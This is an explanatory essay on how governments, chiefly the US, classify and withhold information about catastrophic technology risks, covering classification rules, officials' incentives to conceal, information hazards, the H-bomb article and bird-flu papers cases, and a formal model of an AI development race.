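# Government secrecy about catastrophic technology risks

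## What state secrecy is and what the claim says

State secrecy is a government's practice of keeping information from the public, from foreign powers and often from most of its own officials. Every state does this, chiefly for military plans, intelligence sources and diplomacy. Some of these secrets concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of an event that could kill millions of people or more, such as a nuclear war, an outbreak from a laboratory or a disaster involving advanced AI. Critics charge that national security secrecy systematically hides such dangers from the people who would suffer them. Defenders answer that secrecy often keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would use it to do harm.

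The formal system of state secrecy is fairly new. In the United States, shared markings for defence information only began to take shape in 1936, according to the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway in *Secrecy's End* (2021). Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classification, the formal marking of information as secret, in March 1940. He relied on a 1938 statute about military installations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* finds no sign that Congress had expected the statute to be used this way. A 1951 order extended the power to classify to civilian agencies and made "national security" the ground for classification. Presidents have written the rules by executive order ever since, with one large exception for nuclear weapons.

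### One document, from writing to release

Suppose that in March 2027 an analyst at a US defence agency finishes a twelve-page estimate of the risk from her agency's planned test of a new weapon. She puts the chance of the test going badly wrong, with deaths far outside the test range, at one in two hundred. What happens to her estimate depends mostly on *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), confirms that the order was still in force in August 2026. ISOO is the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system.

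The analyst probably cannot make a new secret herself. That power, called original classification authority, belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials who hold a written delegation. If she thinks her estimate needs protection, she handles it as secret and passes it to an agency with the authority, which has 30 days to decide. To classify the estimate, the official must find that the government owns or controls the information, that it belongs to one of eight categories, and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The categories include weapons systems and the vulnerabilities of systems, installations and projects. An estimate that a weapon test might fail easily fits both.

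The order defines national security as national defence or foreign relations, so the official assesses the harm that disclosure would do to those two things. This test does not include the danger to people who live near the range. A senior official can consider that danger later, in "exceptional cases", and may decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage to national security. That decision is discretionary, and the clause gives nobody a right to challenge it in court.

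Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if it could be expected to cause serious damage, and Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave". The official must also set an end date for the secrecy, normally ten years away and at most 25. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify a document must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower one.

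Often the question never reaches such an official. Agencies keep classification guides, which list the facts about a subject that are secret, at what level and for how long. If the guide for this weapon lists its failure modes as Secret, the analyst marks her pages Secret herself, without needing special authority. Copying the classification of a source or guide into a new document in this way is called derivative classification. A colleague who summarises her secret paragraphs in a briefing must copy the marking too, and a document that draws on several sources takes the longest secrecy period among them. A decision made years earlier by somebody worried about enemy countermeasures can therefore cover a safety estimate that nobody had thought of writing at the time. Hathaway reports that derivative decisions have multiplied since the 1990s.

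To read the classified estimate, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires this particular information for a lawful government task. A cleared safety engineer at another agency may not meet the need-to-know requirement, and the mayor of the nearest town ordinarily won't. For a few programmes, the agency can restrict access further, to a short list of people. Only people with authorized access can challenge the document's classification, and the order says they are "encouraged and expected" to do so when they think it improper. In an emergency, an agency head may show secret information to people without clearances to meet an imminent threat to life, but the information stays classified afterwards.

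Nuclear weapons fall under a different law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the fissile material that bombs and reactors need), and the use of that material to produce energy. The current rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, treats new information within the definition as secret until the Energy Department's director of classification has ruled on it. Restricted Data is therefore secret from the moment it exists, whereas under the executive order somebody has to decide that the estimate is secret, at least by writing a guide. The energy secretary or the deputy secretary can even declare, in writing, that information a private citizen worked out without any government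 contract is Restricted Data.

Documents containing Restricted Data never become public automatically, however old they are, and only the Department of Energy's own reviewers can declassify them, according to the department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a booklet for officials who review old files. In 1954 Congress split off a separate category, Formerly Restricted Data, mainly for information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite the name, this information is still classified and is also exempt from automatic release.

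Suppose a journalist hears of the test in 2031 and files a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 statute that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must search for the records and release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers properly classified information. Another covers material that a different statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, makes secret. A third covers internal advice and deliberation, so the agency can withhold a draft or memo that was never classified. The journalist may get the twelve pages with passages blacked out, or nothing. If the estimate's existence is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. The agency may also classify a document after receiving a request for it, if the document has not been properly released before and a senior official takes part personally.

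Requests sometimes work, usually when backed by a lawsuit. Hathaway recounts that in 2017 the Defense Department classified counts of troops overseas that it had routinely published, and that a suit under the Act eventually led to their release.

Under the executive order, a person can also ask for a declassification review of a particular document. She must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard to do for an estimate whose title is secret. If the agency refuses, she can appeal to an interagency panel whose decisions only the president can overturn. In August 2026 that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, and ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines.

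If no one makes a request, the analyst's estimate stays secret until a scheduled date. If archivists judge it to have permanent historical value, it is declassified automatically on December 31, 2052, even if no one has reviewed it, unless the agency has an approved exemption. Exemptions at 25 years cover information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction and information about current vulnerabilities of systems and installations. At 50 years, in 2077, the only standing grounds for exemption are human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, though agencies can ask for more in extraordinary cases. Keeping it secret past 75 years requires the appeals panel's formal approval. An estimate that archivists judge to have no permanent value can stay secret until the agency is scheduled to destroy it.

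Declassification, the formal removal of secrecy, doesn't guarantee release, because the order lets agencies withhold declassified information where another law allows it. Information can also be released early for reasons that have little to do with the declassification schedule. In July 2026 President Trump said that his acting intelligence director could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). In the same article, a former official warned that cyber tools could be exposed and people could die.

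Other states have different secrecy rules. In Britain, no statute establishes the classification markings (Official, Secret and Top Secret), but the Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes certain disclosures. Most historical records go to the National Archives after about 20 years, and the freedom-of-information law excludes material from the intelligence services outright. The Soviet Union relied on censorship before publication, and the censors' list of forbidden subjects was itself secret. Russia replaced that system with a 1993 law on state secrets, which has three levels and a normal limit of 30 years. China's state secrets law extends well beyond defence to economic and social development, and its 2024 revision added duties to protect "work secrets", official information that falls short of a state secret. An American-style count of classified documents would miss a good deal of what Russia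 and China conceal.

### Secret, withheld or never found out

It would also miss some in Washington. Classification is only one way the public can end up ignorant of a danger, and people arguing about government secrecy tend to conflate it with two others.

The AI order Trump signed in mid-2026 contains a clear example of classification. It tells agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding when an AI model's cyber capabilities are high enough to call for a voluntary government review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

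Withholding means refusing to release information, whether or not it is classified. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a study of how upstream dam failures could affect nuclear power plants, but blacked out parts of it even though it was not classified. The US government's formal label for sensitive material of this kind is "controlled unclassified information". Since 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has issued its guidance on that label and on classified information in a single series.

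Sometimes a government has nothing to release because nobody studied the question. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) showed that for decades American nuclear war planners calculated blast damage but left out fire damage, so no declassification order could have produced their estimate of it.

Shorter secrecy periods help with the first of these problems, narrower exemptions in freedom-of-information law help with the second, and only a duty to investigate helps with the third. A failure to investigate may be deliberate, since an agency that suspects bad news can decline to commission a study. Showing that it was deliberate requires evidence about the decision, such as a rejected proposal or a cancelled budget line, and not just a missing report.

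### The danger and the design

The analyst's twelve pages contain both hazard information and design information. Hazard information is knowledge that a danger exists, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In her pages, this is the figure of one in two hundred and the account of who would die and how far away. Design information is knowledge of how to build or cause the dangerous thing, such as her explanation of how the weapon works and which component could fail. Residents need the figure to decide whether to move away, while the explanation would be far more useful to a foreign weapons laboratory.

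US rules make a similar distinction. The eCFR text as of July 2026 presumes that detailed nuclear weapon designs are Restricted Data. The information it presumes to be unclassified includes the general effects of nuclear weapons, the fact that a weapon has certain safety features, and anything "solely relating to" health, safety or environmental quality. Similarly, the 50-year rule in the executive order keeps an exemption for key design concepts but has none for accident estimates as such.

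A lot depends on the word "solely". An estimate that a warhead might detonate in a fire because a particular switch melts is about public safety and about the switch, so it loses the benefit of that presumption. The same regulation also presumes secret any vulnerability of US weapons to sabotage or unauthorised use, which is hazard information to a citizen and a set of hints to a saboteur. An author can often pull the two apart by giving the probability in an open text and the mechanism in a secret annex, and the executive order tells officials to use such annexes where practicable. Sometimes the split fails, because a bare number lets an expert infer the mechanism, or because news that a thing is possible is itself the valuable part. (Philosophers call a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard.)

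This difficulty already arises in AI policy. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that companies report early signs of dangerous capabilities to government AI safety institutes before releasing a model. The institutes would protect those reports more strictly as the model nears a danger threshold, classifying them if necessary. The paper does not address what the public should be told. Under such a scheme, officials would learn of a hazard sooner, but the warning would become more secret as the danger grew.

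### Three meanings of "systematically"

The claim that governments systematically hide catastrophic dangers can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

On the frequency reading, the claim is that when a government knows of a grave danger, it usually or often keeps the public from learning of it in time. A list of scandals can't establish this, because it contains only concealments that failed and leaves out dangers that officials announced promptly. Testing the claim requires a count of all the grave dangers the government knew about, whether or not it disclosed them. A researcher could take every serious accident in one weapons programme over a fixed period, from files that are now fully open, and check what the government told the public about each at the time.

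The bias reading holds that officials hide hazard information more often, or for longer, than other information of similar sensitivity. Concealment could be frequent without any such bias. Hathaway repeats a complaint by Michael Hayden, who ran both the CIA and the National Security Agency, that an email wishing him a merry Christmas was marked Top Secret. A system that classifies so indiscriminately will hide many hazards without singling them out. A test for bias would compare paragraphs from the same programme and years, some on expected performance and some on the risk of accident, matched for how much each reveals about the design. If the accident paragraphs were released later or with more redactions, that would support the bias reading. Without the matching, the comparison would be weak evidence, because accident reports often describe the parts that failed and so can reveal the design.

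On the structural reading, rules and incentives produce concealment whoever is in office. This can be true even if every official is honest. It is the version that matters most for reform, since replacing officials would not change the concealment. Evidence for it would be an identifiable mechanism and a pattern that persists across administrations and agencies, preferably also across countries. A case where the rules changed and concealment changed with them would be stronger evidence. Hazards that stayed hidden under one set of officials and came out under the next, with the rules unchanged, would count against the structural reading.

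Hathaway argues for a structural explanation of secrecy in general, writing that the classification system's incentives "almost always run in the direction of classifying". That doesn't by itself show that information about hazards is more likely to be classified than other information. The formal incentives look more balanced than she suggests, because Executive Order 13526 provides sanctions for officials who classify improperly as well as for those who disclose classified information. Her case therefore depends largely on how the rules are enforced. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to disclose defence information that could injure the country, and Hathaway finds that no court hearing a prosecution under it has examined whether a classification marking was justified.

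## Why officials conceal hazards

Under the rules, American officials can get into trouble for classifying too much as well as for disclosing too much. Hathaway, who held a Top Secret clearance at the Pentagon in 2014 and 2015, describes the two risks as lopsided in practice. She had seconds to choose a classification level, and she had to do it before writing a memo or even an email, because unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work each ran on a separate computer system. Moving a document up a level later was slow, and moving it down was nearly impossible. As far as she knew, nobody in the offices she worked with ever faced discipline for choosing too high a level. Choosing too low a level could ruin a career and might do real damage to the country, so every incentive favoured the higher one.

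She notes in a footnote that officials who have to work with people without clearances are an exception, because they feel pressure not to classify. This suggests that officials classify because of what the job rewards more than because of a secretive temperament.

Overclassification doesn't require bad incentives. In the mid-1970s, David Bell and Leonard La Padula worked out, with Defense Department funding, how a computer system with several security levels should behave. Under their two rules, nobody may read information above their clearance, and nobody may move information to a lower level. Information can therefore only move upwards, and Hathaway reports that in their model everything drifted to the highest level.

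The reaction to an accidental release can last for years. In the late 1990s the Energy Department accidentally released information about the US nuclear programme. Congress halted automatic declassification for several months, then ordered a review of files that agencies had already declassified. An ISOO official told Hathaway that agencies became more cautious afterwards about all their secrets, nuclear or not.

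These pressures act on individuals, but the German sociologist Max Weber, writing around the time of the First World War, thought that bureaucracies as a whole seek secrecy because it gives them power. An administration that knows things its political masters don't is hard to overrule or even criticise. Hathaway quotes him calling the official secret "the specific invention of bureaucracy", and he thought such secrecy justified in only a few areas. She also quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who gives a more practical reason, which is that concealment lets administrators correct mistakes and change course without having to explain themselves. For example, an agency that keeps its accident estimate secret can replace a faulty switch next year without being asked why it ran the test this year.

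In the 1990s Congress set up a commission on secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) described secrecy as an unusual form of government regulation because the public cannot know its extent or content. Residents near a weapons range, for example, can't campaign against a classification decision they have never heard of, as they could against a speed limit they dislike.

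The commission found that about three million people in government and industry could classify information, that accountability "barely exists", and that agencies had few incentives to declassify anything. It complained that officials deciding whether to classify information considered only how disclosure might damage national security. It proposed a statute that would have made them also weigh the benefit to the public. Hathaway reports that nobody acted on the proposal.

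The numbers support this account only loosely. The commission noted that classification actions were falling, to an estimated 3.6 million in 1995, even though officials faced roughly the same incentives it was criticising. Hathaway's figures for derivative decisions rise from about 23 million in 2008 to 95 million in 2012 and then fall to about 50 million, but a good part of the early rise came from a new way of counting. She also points out that nobody knows how many documents the government produced, so the share that officials classified is unknown. None of these counts separates information about hazards from other classified information.

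### Secrets nobody knows to ask about

Moynihan's comparison with regulation fits some secrets better than others. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) sorts secrets by how well officials hide that they are hiding something. If residents near the range know that a risk estimate exists and that the agency won't release it, the estimate is a shallow secret. They can sue, or draw their own conclusions from the refusal. If a small group of similarly placed officials has kept the estimate's existence from everyone else, it is a deep secret. Most secrets lie between the two. Their depth depends on how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

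Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to private disputes in 1988. She argued that the target of a shallow secret can decide whether to investigate, while the target of a deep one has no reason to. Deep secrecy also hampers freedom-of-information requests because, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) observes, people find it hard to request a document they don't know exists.

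Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, but he is more cautious about inferring motive from depth. Scheppele's work implies that people who hide the fact that they are keeping a secret are more often acting in bad faith, and Pozen offers a surprise birthday party as a counterexample. Officials may keep a weapons programme deeply secret simply to prevent an enemy from learning about it.

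Officials also keep deep secrets from each other. Hathaway describes the compartments that hold some of the most sensitive American programmes, each with its own list of approved readers and often a secret codeword. If a compartment covers one country, its members probably can't ask the government's regional experts how neighbouring countries would react to an operation. In the late 1940s, most senior members of the Truman administration outside the Atomic Energy Commission didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A compartment can also leave a hazard undiscovered if an engineer who would have spotted it isn't approved to read about it.

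Hathaway's evidence that secrecy produces bad decisions comes mostly from participants. The chairman of the commission on the September 11 attacks blamed barriers to sharing information for the intelligence failure, and a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said that extreme secrecy had led to "a lot of mistakes" in the Bush administration's surveillance programme. A former official also told her that Bill Casey, as CIA director, moved about 80% of satellite imagery from compartmented access down to the ordinary Secret level so that the military could use it. The official knew of no harm that followed, but this is one man's recollection, and any such harm might well be secret.

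The historian Matthew Connelly argues that intelligence agencies and secret laboratories grew unchecked after the Second World War, and that secrets have piled up until nobody can protect the vital ones. This summary of his view comes from *How US Government Secrecy Compromises National Security*, the notice for a talk he gave while director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). (His statistical work on classified files addresses a separate question, whether concealment is systematic.) Hathaway notes that the US government had so much secret material that it hired contractors such as Dell to help manage it, and that Edward Snowden was working for Dell when he began downloading files from the National Security Agency. Each extra secret makes all the others a little harder to guard, but the official who adds it is barely affected.

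Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse who has also worked at CSER, argued in *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 essay for the BBC, that most catastrophic risk comes from a small number of powerful, secretive organisations, including nuclear-armed militaries, fossil-fuel companies and big technology firms. If he is right, much hazard information would be secret even if no official particularly wanted to hide hazards, because it comes from organisations that hide most of what they do. Concealment would then be frequent, but showing that officials are biased towards concealing hazards would still require separate evidence.

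### Agencies that judge their own risks

An agency that runs a dangerous project often also decides whether the danger is acceptable. Eric Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, thinks it will usually decide badly. He notes that American regulators often step in when a private firm's activity carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. In 2000 the Energy Department's Brookhaven laboratory started a particle collider on the strength of a much looser bound on a far worse outcome. Johnson accepts that agencies can regulate other people well, and confines his criticism to risks they create themselves. (He wants courts to review those decisions.)

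Officials conceal hazards partly because of what economists call moral hazard, in which one person enjoys a benefit while someone else bears the risk. Johnson gives the example of space shuttle astronaut Mike Mullane, whose emergency job on one flight was to jettison the escape hatch on the lower deck. Mullane instead stayed upstairs during re-entry to watch the view until the G-forces put him on the floor, a choice that also endangered his four crewmates. He also wrote that astronauts were "terrified of saying anything that might jeopardize our place in line to space". Since they kept quiet about risks to their own lives, it would be surprising if managers spoke up more readily about risks to strangers.

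Commitment to a project can also lead officials to conceal hazards, even when they aren't worried about their careers. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton approved the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. Compton knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster, and he chose not to tell the university's president. He later explained that the president could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong". Johnson sees a similar attitude at Brookhaven, where the head of physics wrote in 1957 that he would bar any physicist, however good, from the accelerator if his temperament might harm cooperation. Johnson infers that a physicist who raised a catastrophe scenario there could expect to suffer for it. This is plausible, though the passage he quotes does not mention safety.

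Misjudgment is another reason officials conceal hazards. People worry less about losses that are years away, neglect small probabilities, and judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which doesn't work for a disaster that has never happened. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that experts are less prone to such errors. Johnson, drawing on the legal scholar David Dana, replies that the differences are small and that experts are more overconfident than other people. At the first atomic test, the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about one kiloton and stood in the open five miles away. The yield was 18.6 kilotons. Self-interest can't explain his mistake, because he was exposed to the blast himself.

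Johnson chose his stories to show experts underrating danger, and he doesn't count the times they overrated it. The stories therefore establish that experts make this error, but not how often. Underrating a danger is also a little different from concealing it. An official who sincerely believes that a danger is negligible won't feel that she is hiding anything, and may never order the study that would prove her wrong.

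### A model of one official's choice

A small model shows how far career incentives alone could go. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

An official has a secret estimate that a weapons programme has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people. The programme will run for thirty years, and she will leave her post in three. She has the authority to release the estimate, but she withholds it if her expected personal loss from releasing it is greater than from withholding it. An expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size.

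| What might happen to her | Chance | Her loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She releases the estimate and her superiors punish her | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| She withholds it, the accident happens while she is in post, and an inquiry traces the warning to her | 0.3% × 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,500 |
| She withholds it, the accident happens in the 27 years after she leaves, and an inquiry still traces the warning to her | 2.7% × 2% | $200,000 | about $100 |
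| She withholds it and somebody leaks it, with no accident | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |

The hypothetical official withholds the information because withholding has an expected cost to her of about $6,600, while releasing it would cost her $60,000. About nine-tenths of the accident risk comes after she leaves, when an inquiry is unlikely to reach her. Johnson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observed much the same about real managers. Many dangers stay latent until the manager has moved on, and few managers suffer for neglecting safety even after an accident.

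An accident that would kill one million people has about a 3% chance of happening over thirty years, so the public faces roughly 30,000 expected deaths. If publicity would have halved the risk, her silence adds about 15,000 expected deaths, none of which appear in the table. Her own expected cost would still be $6,600 if the accident killed a hundred million people, because she would lose the same career. It would fall if the accident killed everyone, because there would be no inquiry.

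The annual risk of an accident would have to reach about one in 27 before withholding the estimate became the worse choice for her, but a 12% chance of a leak is enough. If each person who knows about the estimate has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, she does better to release it once thirteen people know. If the chance is 0.1% each, more than 120 people can know before release becomes the better choice. In this model, the number of people who know, one of Pozen's measures of a secret's depth, affects her decision far more than the number who might die.

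The result also depends heavily on the first row. If the chance of punishment for release is 3% instead of 30%, release costs her $6,000 and she publishes. Hathaway's account of the Pentagon is evidence that the real imbalance is large, but it comes from one person's experience of classifying documents, most of which presumably didn't concern catastrophes. Laws can also change the calculation. NASA had strong institutional reasons to play down the danger of launching its plutonium-powered Cassini probe, but environmental law required it to prepare a statement of the possible harms, and opponents could sue if the statement was inadequate. The model also leaves out conscience, and some officials do disclose dangers even when doing so harms them greatly.

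### Routine, embarrassment and panic

Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* doesn't fit this model well, because it attributes a huge omission by American war planners to organisational routine, not to anyone weighing a personal risk. The planners had learned from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War to think of targets as structures that blast would knock down. They paid for research on blast and wrote handbooks for calculating it. They thought fire was too unpredictable to calculate, so for decades they did little of the research that might have made it predictable. For large weapons, fire would often have destroyed a bigger area than blast did. Although ignoring fire could have helped planners justify more bombs for the same targets, they also left it out of top-secret plans meant for their own use, which is hard to explain as an attempt to mislead the public.

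A simpler competing explanation is that officials conceal hazards to avoid embarrassment. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but a former official told Hathaway that the rule has had little effect. Her clearest case concerns past conduct, with no future danger. The Senate Intelligence Committee finished its report on the CIA's torture of detainees in 2012, but the CIA held up publication until December 2014, when a redacted summary came out. If officials feared only embarrassment, they would hide a bomb that their own crew had dropped by accident, even long after the danger had passed, but they would have no reason to hide a hazard that was nobody's fault.

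An official who conceals a hazard for fear of panic may have no personal stake in the secrecy. She thinks that people will flee or hoard if they learn how large the risk is, and that their reaction will do more harm than the hazard. Disaster researchers have generally found mass panic to be rare, but she can be sincere and mistaken. Her behaviour should still differ from that of a colleague who is protecting a career. She would warn the mayor and the hospitals in confidence, and publish once the danger was over. She would also keep quiet about a danger created by a foreign government or a rival agency, which the colleague would be glad to publicise.

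A historian with the complete file on the analyst's weapon test could look for these differences. If the file contains no estimate, a rejected proposal for a study would point to a deliberate choice. If nobody proposed a study, and the agency's standard methods also left out facts that would have helped its case, routine is the better explanation. If the file does contain an estimate, the historian can check who received it and whether it was released soon after the responsible official left, with no change in the weapon or the enemy. That timing would suggest that concern for the official's career had kept it secret. An agency worried about enemies would be more likely to publish the one-in-two-hundred figure and keep the explanation of the failing component secret, at least where the figure revealed nothing useful to them.

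Compton's silence in Chicago doesn't fit any of the three rival explanations. By his own account, he was protecting the experiment. The model could explain his case by treating the loss of a cherished project as a personal loss, but if every motive is treated that way, no observation could contradict the model. It is more useful when limited to careers, budgets and reputations, and it will then sometimes be wrong. Officials rarely write down that they are afraid for their jobs, so distribution lists and release dates are usually better evidence of their motives than the reasons stamped on the file.

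## When secrecy makes people safer

In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the absorption as far too high, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Historians dispute how much the reliance on heavy water contributed to the project's failure, since cost and low priority also held it back. Still, withholding Fermi's measurement for a few years may have denied Germany its easiest route to a reactor, and the public's safety did not depend on knowing the result.

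Secrecy can make people safer whatever its motive. An official who classifies a document to protect her career may also keep it from someone who would misuse it.

### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these hazards by the form the information takes and by the kind of harm it does. The forms that matter most for government secrets are data, ideas and attention.

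A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable weapons laboratory may be able to work out the details once it has the idea that fission could drive a bomb, or proof that someone else's bomb worked. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many possible methods to consider, and a government that discusses its worst vulnerabilities shortens their search.

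In the analyst's twelve pages, the description of the failing component is a data hazard, and the mere fact that heat can set the weapon off is an idea hazard. Even the figure of one in two hundred could be an attention hazard. If the agency publishes a risk estimate for only one of forty weapons, a saboteur knows which weapon to study, even if the component's weakness has been in an engineering journal for years.

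Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This complicates Pozen's view that deep secrets are the hardest to justify. For design information, a deep secret may protect people better than a visibly redacted document, because nobody goes looking for it.

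Bostrom leaves open how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information, and he doesn't conclude that governments should keep more secrets. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing. He also suggests alternatives to suppression, such as spending less on making dangerous discoveries. For example, a country far ahead in weapons may gain little from secret research, because it may be unable to keep weapons secret for long once they are more than about a generation ahead. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their work must stay hidden.

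### The hydrogen bomb article

Governments could publish information about a technology's hazards and keep its design secret if the two were easy to separate. In 1979 an American court tried to separate them. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works, which Morland had pieced together from public sources.

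According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to claim Morland's conclusions as Restricted Data, even though he had reached them himself. On March 9, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing any Restricted Data in the article, which left it free to print the rest.

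The secretaries of state and defence told the court that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. Morland answered that if the information in his article wasn't already public, it ought to be. Warren asked the magazine, without success, to censor the secret material voluntarily, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. On March 28 he granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear weapons.

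In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that covered much of the same material as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded* notes that independent experts thought the article contained no "secret" to building a hydrogen bomb.

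Warren's decision makes more sense than its outcome suggests. He couldn't be sure how much the article would help a foreign laboratory, but wrongly allowing publication would have been the worse mistake, because a magazine can print a suppressed article a year later, while a published design can't be taken back. However, the injunction lasted only about six months, and the lawsuit made a small magazine's article famous. By claiming that the article contained Restricted Data, officials also hinted to foreign weapons designers that Morland had got something right.

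### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 dispute of 2011 and 2012 concerned unclassified research. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. It didn't pass easily from person to person, but two teams with American government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

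The papers included both a warning that bird flu could probably evolve to spread between people and the genetic changes and methods that had made it spread between ferrets. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government had no power to order these cuts, so it asked the journals to make them. The editors delayed publication and asked how scientists with a legitimate need would get the omitted details.

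In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group, mostly flu researchers, that favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The group argued that countries monitoring bird flu could then look for the dangerous mutations. It also saw no practical way to decide who should receive a restricted version, and in which countries, or to keep it from leaking.

In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets which caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The Dutch government also insisted that he get an export licence, which he did under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

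The attempt to separate the hazard from the design failed partly because the list of mutations was useful for both. A laboratory testing dead poultry and a laboratory trying to make a pandemic virus would want the same list. The six dissenters weren't necessarily wrong, since the absence of a known attack using the papers says little about a danger that might take decades to appear. (Later US rules on dangerous pathogen research put more weight on reviewing experiments before they begin.)

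Partial disclosure still has some value when full separation fails. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a scale from a bare idea, through a concept paper and detailed methods, to a finished product that anyone can use. The less a researcher shares, the more skill someone needs to misuse the work. But Hagendorff expects the skill needed to fall as tools improve. In 2019, companies such as OpenAI were withholding the full versions of their riskier AI models while free websites offered much the same services. Withholding details therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

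### A race in which ignorance is safer

The best-known formal argument that openness can be dangerous concerns rivals, not terrorists. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race to build a powerful technology. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any race in which finishing first matters and taking fewer safety precautions helps a team win.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds the technology. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because going from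 complete safety to no precautions adds only one point to a team's score.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds ε to its risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

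*s* = µ/(*en*), with a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the same reasoning gives

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take risks here that strong teams can avoid. With *D* = *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)*D*] when µ is below *D* and *D*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] when µ is above it.

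If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1,

which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when µ is below *e*. When µ is larger, the formula gains an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ].

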